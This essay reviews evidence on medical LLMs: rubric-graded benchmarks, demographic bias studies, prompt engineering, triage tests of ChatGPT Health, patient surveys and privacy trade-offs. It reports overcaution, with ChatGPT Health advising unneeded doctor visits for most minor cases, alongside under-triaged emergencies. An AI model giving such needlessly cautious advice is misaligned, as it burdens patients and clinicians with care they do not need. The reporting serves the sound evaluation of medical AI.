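Good scores on medical benchmarks would not rule out serious errors. In the leading benchmarks, an LLM grades each answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in answers and graded them again. The score often did not change, including in one example where the dose was a hundred times too high. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the planted errors and judged that about 80% would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. The rubrics caught errors best when they listed the specific fact to check, and did worse on errors that their writers had not expected.

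### Biased advice

In an interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2024), Meskó named "consciously fighting against bias in AI" as one of three ethical priorities. He argued that skewed training data skew a model's advice, so some patients get the wrong care or get care too late. He would require developers to use representative data.

Researchers can test the middle part of this account by giving a model the same case repeatedly and changing only the description of the patient. Omar and others at Mount Sinai in New York did this with nine LLMs and 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures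 or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Omar and colleagues saw no improvement when they repeated the test with GPT-5 on 500 cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, the model recommended mental health screening in every case.

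This supports Meskó's claim that advice can be skewed, though not always in the direction he feared. For several marginalised groups, the advice was to give more urgent care, not later care. A needless invasive procedure is still wrong care, but these findings come from written cases, not from following real patients.

A later study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found much less bias. It varied only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. To reduce noise, it compared each answer with the answer for a white man with the same case and random seed. The larger of its experiments covered 17 models, and none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The ratings of pain severity were practically equal. The opioid results were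 less certain because the smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Young and Matthews did not test labels such as homelessness or sexual orientation, which include the ones with the most striking results at Mount Sinai, and because pain ratings are a different task from emergency decisions. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between the two, from a test on 705 dental X-rays. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all changed their recommendations with the patient's race or sex, but by less than 6% of one step on the rating scales. The choice of model mattered far more. The three models agreed on the diagnosis hardly more often than chance, and in the pain study the same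 white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

Representative data would help where a group is missing from the training set, as with skin photos that show few dark-skinned patients, but not much where the data accurately record unequal care. American doctors have given Black patients less pain treatment than white patients, and a model could learn this from a representative set of records. Saravi and colleagues describe an older algorithm that used healthcare costs as a measure of illness and so overlooked sick Black patients, who had less access to care. More records from Black patients would not have corrected that choice of measure. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found some promise in other remedies, including changes to the prompt and debiasing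 algorithms. Requiring tests of the advice a finished product gives different patients would probably catch more bias than a rule about its training data.

### Prompt engineering as a medical skill

Education is the remedy Meskó stresses most. In the multimodal paper he asked medical schools to teach prompt engineering, the skill of wording and refining instructions to an LLM, along with basic data science and AI ethics. He thought understanding AI could become as crucial to future physicians as anatomy or biochemistry. Doctors would then guide patients who use AI themselves, and would disclose their own use of it in patients' care. According to INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, California's law AB 3030 now requires health providers to disclose generative AI in communication with patients.

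Meskó had already written a tutorial for doctors that October, *Prompt Engineering as an Important Emerging Skill for Medical Professionals* (2023). One of his examples begins with "Describe the healing process after knee surgery". This does not specify the operation, the period or the reader, so the model will probably give a general overview. Meskó's better version asks what a patient can typically expect during the first six weeks. The tutorial also advises users to give context and describe the output they want. A doctor could therefore ask for a week-by-week list for a 65-year-old after a total knee replacement, with the symptoms that require a call to the surgeon the same day. Asking for those symptoms would bring up the warning signs missing from the swollen-knee scenario.

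The final prompt should produce a more useful answer, but the tutorial contains no test of whether such prompts reduce errors. They might even increase some kinds of error, because a very specific question can require facts that rarely appear in the training text.

There is better evidence for prompts that target specific errors. When Omar and colleagues added a single mitigation prompt to their test, GPT-5 accepted the planted detail in 7.67% of runs instead of 65%. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that asking models to reason step by step or letting them search for information also reduced hallucinations, but a significant number remained. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cautions that the evidence for elaborate prompting comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, with much less from the untidy information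 doctors work with. If one standard instruction removes most errors of a certain kind, it makes more sense for the developer to build it in than for every doctor to remember it.

How well people prompt also depends on what they already know. In *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, medical students learned to prompt with practice, but those with a stronger grasp of biochemistry wrote more precise prompts and were better at correcting the model's mistakes. Most patients lack the medical knowledge needed to write a well-designed prompt, especially when they are anxious, according to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*. This supports Meskó's wish for doctors to act as guides, but it also means a course in prompting cannot replace anatomy or biochemistry.

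### Checking every answer

The tutorial tells users to "verify every single response" with a qualified health professional. For a patient, this may mean making an appointment, which they perhaps used the chatbot to avoid. A doctor can check the response personally but has to find the time. Looking up one drug dose is quick, but an omission from a summary is harder to check because there is no suspicious sentence to look up.

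Doctors also tend to become less careful when a system is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. *Navigating the Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, on the medical education site LITFL, reports that warnings about this help less than training that exposes users to occasional deliberate errors, which made them more careful and led them to check more. Medical schools could easily add such exercises to the lessons Meskó wants, and the exercises would probably do more for safety than better wording. Even so, a busy doctor will have to check selectively, starting with doses, drug interactions and advice to wait, and will miss some errors elsewhere.

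Since 2023, Meskó has asked for clinical trials to test whether patients end up better off. In the multimodal paper he wanted prospective trials to show that AI improves on current care without harmful side effects. For the knee patient, a trial could compare how quickly people with a clot or an infection reach a doctor with and without the model, which no benchmark measures. In *What If Generative AI Turned To Be A Flop In Healthcare?*, Meskó (2026) calls it "a major red flag" if years go by without solid trials. The article is dated May 2026, though much of it reads as older. He does not say how many years would be too many, and he still expects generative AI to succeed because anyone can try it. He got the three reassuring answers about chemotherapy by trying it himself, but a trial would have to show much more than that.

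## Patients' use of chatbots, privacy and trust in 2026

In July 2023, Meskó and Topol observed that patients were bringing doctors answers from ChatGPT as well as search results about their symptoms, and called this a new challenge for physicians. But they also hoped chatbots could give patients more autonomy than search engines had, because a chatbot can assess a person's own data, symptoms and concerns. For example, it can take account of the patient's age, medicines and last blood test, which a web page written for general readers can't.

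The health research organisation KFF surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% had asked a chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year. Search engines were still about twice as popular, and roughly one adult in six had used AI to help decide whether to seek care. In a KFF survey in June, 29% said they used AI for health information every month, nearly double the share two years before, according to The Star's *Using AI for healthcare advice* (2026).

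Some of these people had little choice about being autonomous. Most users wanted a quick answer, but 19% gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. Of those who asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor, though the survey cannot show how many of them needed to.

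### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users could connect their medical records, Apple Health and other apps, which comes close to the individual assessment Meskó and Topol had in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) gives the number of people asking ChatGPT about health as over 230 million a week. That figure covers all of ChatGPT, because the new service opened only to a small group from a waitlist. On 23 July OpenAI began offering it to all logged-in adult users in the United States. By then the weekly figure was over 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

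OpenAI described the service as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and intended use helps determine whether the law treats a product as a medical device. But the service also performs triage, since OpenAI said in the same announcement that physicians had helped shape how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested this function within days of the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 texts, and a version of GPT-5-mini produced all 960 responses.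 The chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers beforehand.

Press accounts differ on whether the chatbot underrated "over half" of all cases or only of emergencies. The figure covers only emergencies, which the chatbot underrated in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). Those responses came from four texts about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The chatbot underrated the asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it underrated the emergency in none of 128 responses. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would underrate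 emergencies in general, because it mostly reflects one kind of asthma attack.

The asthma patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one answer, the model identified his slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same cases to six newer general models, but not to ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the models underrated the urgency of the four emergency texts in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%, and when they asked for a single letter instead, it fell to 21%. In every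 free-text "miss", the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, and often going to the emergency department if, for example, blood sugar was high. The scale had no level between "now" and "24 to 48 hours", so this advice counted as too slow. The physician who checked a sample doubted that the asthma case had to be an emergency.

An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar objection, saying the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

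These objections weaken the headline figure more than they weaken the worry behind it. Conditional advice is useful only to a patient who can check whether the condition is met, and someone without a glucose meter can't check their blood sugar. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), respiratory physicians graded ordinary written answers from July 2026 instead of multiple-choice ones. Of 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Even at the lowest of these rates, a chatbot would advise four in 50 very sick people to wait too long.

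Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault largely unrelated to the triage scale. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. In one case, a patient had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no test results, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. When Meskó earlier praised chatbots as a "safe space", he did not address such a case.

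### What goes wrong in the conversation

A patient may leave out much of the information a model needs, while a written test case includes all of it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this problem with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read a scenario, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, then listed possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

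| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a possible condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, so they got narrow answers.

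People also had trouble picking the right conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. Chats contained an average of 2.2 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models made mistakes too. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

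Doctors deal with missing information by asking for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites Hampton and colleagues' classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. Meskó's remedy, better prompting, can help only up to a point, because a patient who does not know that the speed of onset matters in a headache will not think to mention it. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask. Newer models sometimes do this, and 37% of the free-text answers Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected contained a direct question to the patient.

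The models in the randomised study are old by now, and the participants were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave more out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it unclear whether real users will benefit. When they had LLMs play the patients, the simulated patients did better than people and their results predicted people's results poorly, so developers cannot replace human testing with simulation.

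Some doctors who know these problems still favour the tools. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, told OPB that he encourages patients to use them. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher, thinks the tools do more good than harm if people use them appropriately, according to Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026).

### Patients who acted on the advice

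Patients have both credited chatbots with speeding their care and blamed them for delaying it. The Star describes a traveller whom ChatGPT urged to find a professional. An X-ray showed pneumonia, and she thought she would probably have delayed treatment without the chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" led him to delay care for a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Meskó's invented knee patient also faced the danger of such a clot when the model booked an appointment for the following week.

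When OpenAI began offering its health service to all US adults a few days later, it warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and encouraged them to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

The pastor's claim may depend on the transcript. If he left out a symptom, as many of Bean's participants did, a court would have to consider whether the chatbot should have asked about it. This is an example of the liability question that Meskó and Topol left unanswered.

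### Tasks, staff shortages and the interface

On 7 October 2026, Meskó (2026) described his current view of the field in *Five Ideas That Help Make Sense of AI in Medicine*. His ideas apply to ChatGPT Health, though he does not discuss it there.

Meskó argues that AI will replace tasks rather than professions. A physician gathers information, documents visits, talks to patients, interprets images and makes decisions under uncertainty, and AI will affect each of these differently. Whether AI will replace radiologists is therefore the wrong question in his view, and he would ask instead which tasks AI can do, which it should do, and how the doctor's role then changes.

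A health system could start by using AI for one small task, such as prescribing acne cream. The AI might be limited to a short list of treatments applied to the skin, with a physician approving every prescription for the first 100 patients and checking a sample after that.

This would be a sensible way to hand over a task, because the possible harm is small and the physician would catch early mistakes in time. But 100 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. Even if the physician found no serious errors in them, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, since at that rate about one in twenty sets of 100 cases would contain none. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream but not for chest pain. ChatGPT Health had no comparable limit on its tasks, and no doctor approved its answers.

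Meskó next argues that health systems will adopt AI because they have to. He cites a World Health Organization forecast of a global shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, and doubts that countries can train enough people to keep up with an ageing population. The shortage is a good reason to expect adoption, but it is not evidence that the tools save work. An overcautious chatbot gives doctors more patients to see, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to minor cases. It usually told a young man with a three-day sore throat and barely any fever to see a doctor, unless he reported normal test results.

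He also thinks the real breakthrough of LLMs may be the interface. Health care keeps its information in many separate systems, and people have had to learn how to use each one. With an LLM, he writes, the software learns how to interact with people, so a patient or a doctor can just ask a question. This develops his 2023 idea of multimodal models as a gateway to medical AI. The randomised study complicates this view, because the models had most of the medical knowledge they needed but their conversations with users failed. A plain-language interface makes asking easy, but it can also make it harder for patients to notice that they have asked the wrong question.

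### The MRI comparison

Meskó's view of trust has changed the most. In his 2023 paper on multimodal models, he called understanding how a model makes its predictions "crucial for trust and safety". With Topol, he also wanted doctors and patients to receive explanations for an AI's recommendations. In October 2026, he compared AI to an MRI scanner. Physicians rely on its images without understanding all of the physics, because the scanner has been validated, regulated and used in clinics for years. By the same reasoning, he now wants evidence that an AI system works, validation for the situation in question, known limitations, regulatory oversight and clear responsibility when something goes wrong.

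There is a good case for the change. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the basis of trials, even though nobody fully understands how they work. An LLM's explanation can also mislead. In the asthma case, the model gave a fluent, medically literate reason for the wrong advice that might well have reassured a worried patient.

But an MRI scanner has a fixed purpose, to make images of the body. A technician can check it against a test object whose contents are known, and a trained radiologist interprets the images. ChatGPT accepts any question, and the patient both operates it and interprets the answer, so validation "for the situation" has to cover an enormous number of situations. ChatGPT Health recognised every textbook stroke but almost never recognised how severe one asthma attack was, and patients had no way to know whether it would assess their own case correctly.

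The product also changes faster than a scanner does. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a version of GPT-5-mini in January, and by July OpenAI was offering newer models, so a regulator who had validated the first version would have had to start again. The output is less repeatable than a scanner's, too. When Xiao and colleagues asked each question again in a new chat, Grok's answers were clinically consistent for only 85% of questions, and ChatGPT's for 94%.

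The comparison works much better for a tool like the imagined acne prescriber, which would have one purpose, a short list of possible outputs and a physician to check them. Meskó's five conditions are reasonable for such a product. A general chatbot does not yet meet them, especially those on validation and responsibility, so by his own standard patients have less reason to trust it than the comparison suggests.

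Meskó writes that a major challenge will be to make medical AI trustworthy enough for people to use it. Yet KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health already trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable information, compared with 18% of those who had not. For a general chatbot, the harder problem may be that people trust it more than the evidence justifies.

### Privacy as a trade-off

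In 2023 Meskó and Topol wanted regulators to ensure that patient data used for training were "fully anonymized". Later that year Meskó hoped that future models would protect privacy through federated learning or differential privacy. In his October 2026 article, under the heading "We cannot have powerful medical AI without losing our privacy", he argues that people cannot have both perfect privacy and an AI that knows their medical history. He says they should decide which data to share, with whom, for what purpose, under what safeguards and for what benefit.

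The new position is more realistic about anonymisation. Years of appointments and a rare diagnosis can identify a patient even without a name, and removing enough detail to prevent this leaves a model much less to learn from.

The methods he hoped for in 2023 also have drawbacks. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, but those changes can still reveal something about the records. Differential privacy adds random noise to the training. It guarantees that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an outsider learns very little about whether that person was in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, so the method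 already involved the trade-off Meskó describes in 2026.

Meskó's article puts less emphasis on who sets the privacy terms. HIPAA binds a hospital that holds a patient's records, but it does not cover consumer health apps, as Goldman (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*. Once a patient gives one of these apps a copy of the records, the protection depends largely on the company's promises and on general consumer law. OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or the conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising, and to delete synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source.

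A company can revise such terms. In January, OpenAI said that information from Health would "never flow back" into a user's other chats. By July, ChatGPT could draw on connected records in any conversation with the user's permission. OpenAI explained that over 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside Health. The change is convenient, and by default ChatGPT asks before it uses the records. But a patient who connected records in January because Health was kept separate from other chats would have found six months later that a permission prompt had replaced that separation.

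Many people accept terms like these despite being uncomfortable with them. According to KFF, 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65% of those who had uploaded it were worried about its privacy. Meskó's call for a more mature conversation about the trade-off assumes that patients can bargain, but someone who uploads a blood test because no doctor is available has little power to do so.

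Another proposal is to run the model on the patient's own phone or computer, so the records never leave it. Meskó treats training a model and using it together, but only training requires data from many patients. To answer one patient's question, the model needs only that patient's records, and no company has to receive them. The model would have to be smaller and probably weaker, since the strongest ones need far more computing power than a phone has. Errors would also be harder to detect, because neither the developer nor a regulator would see the conversations, so more of the oversight Meskó wants would have to happen before release.
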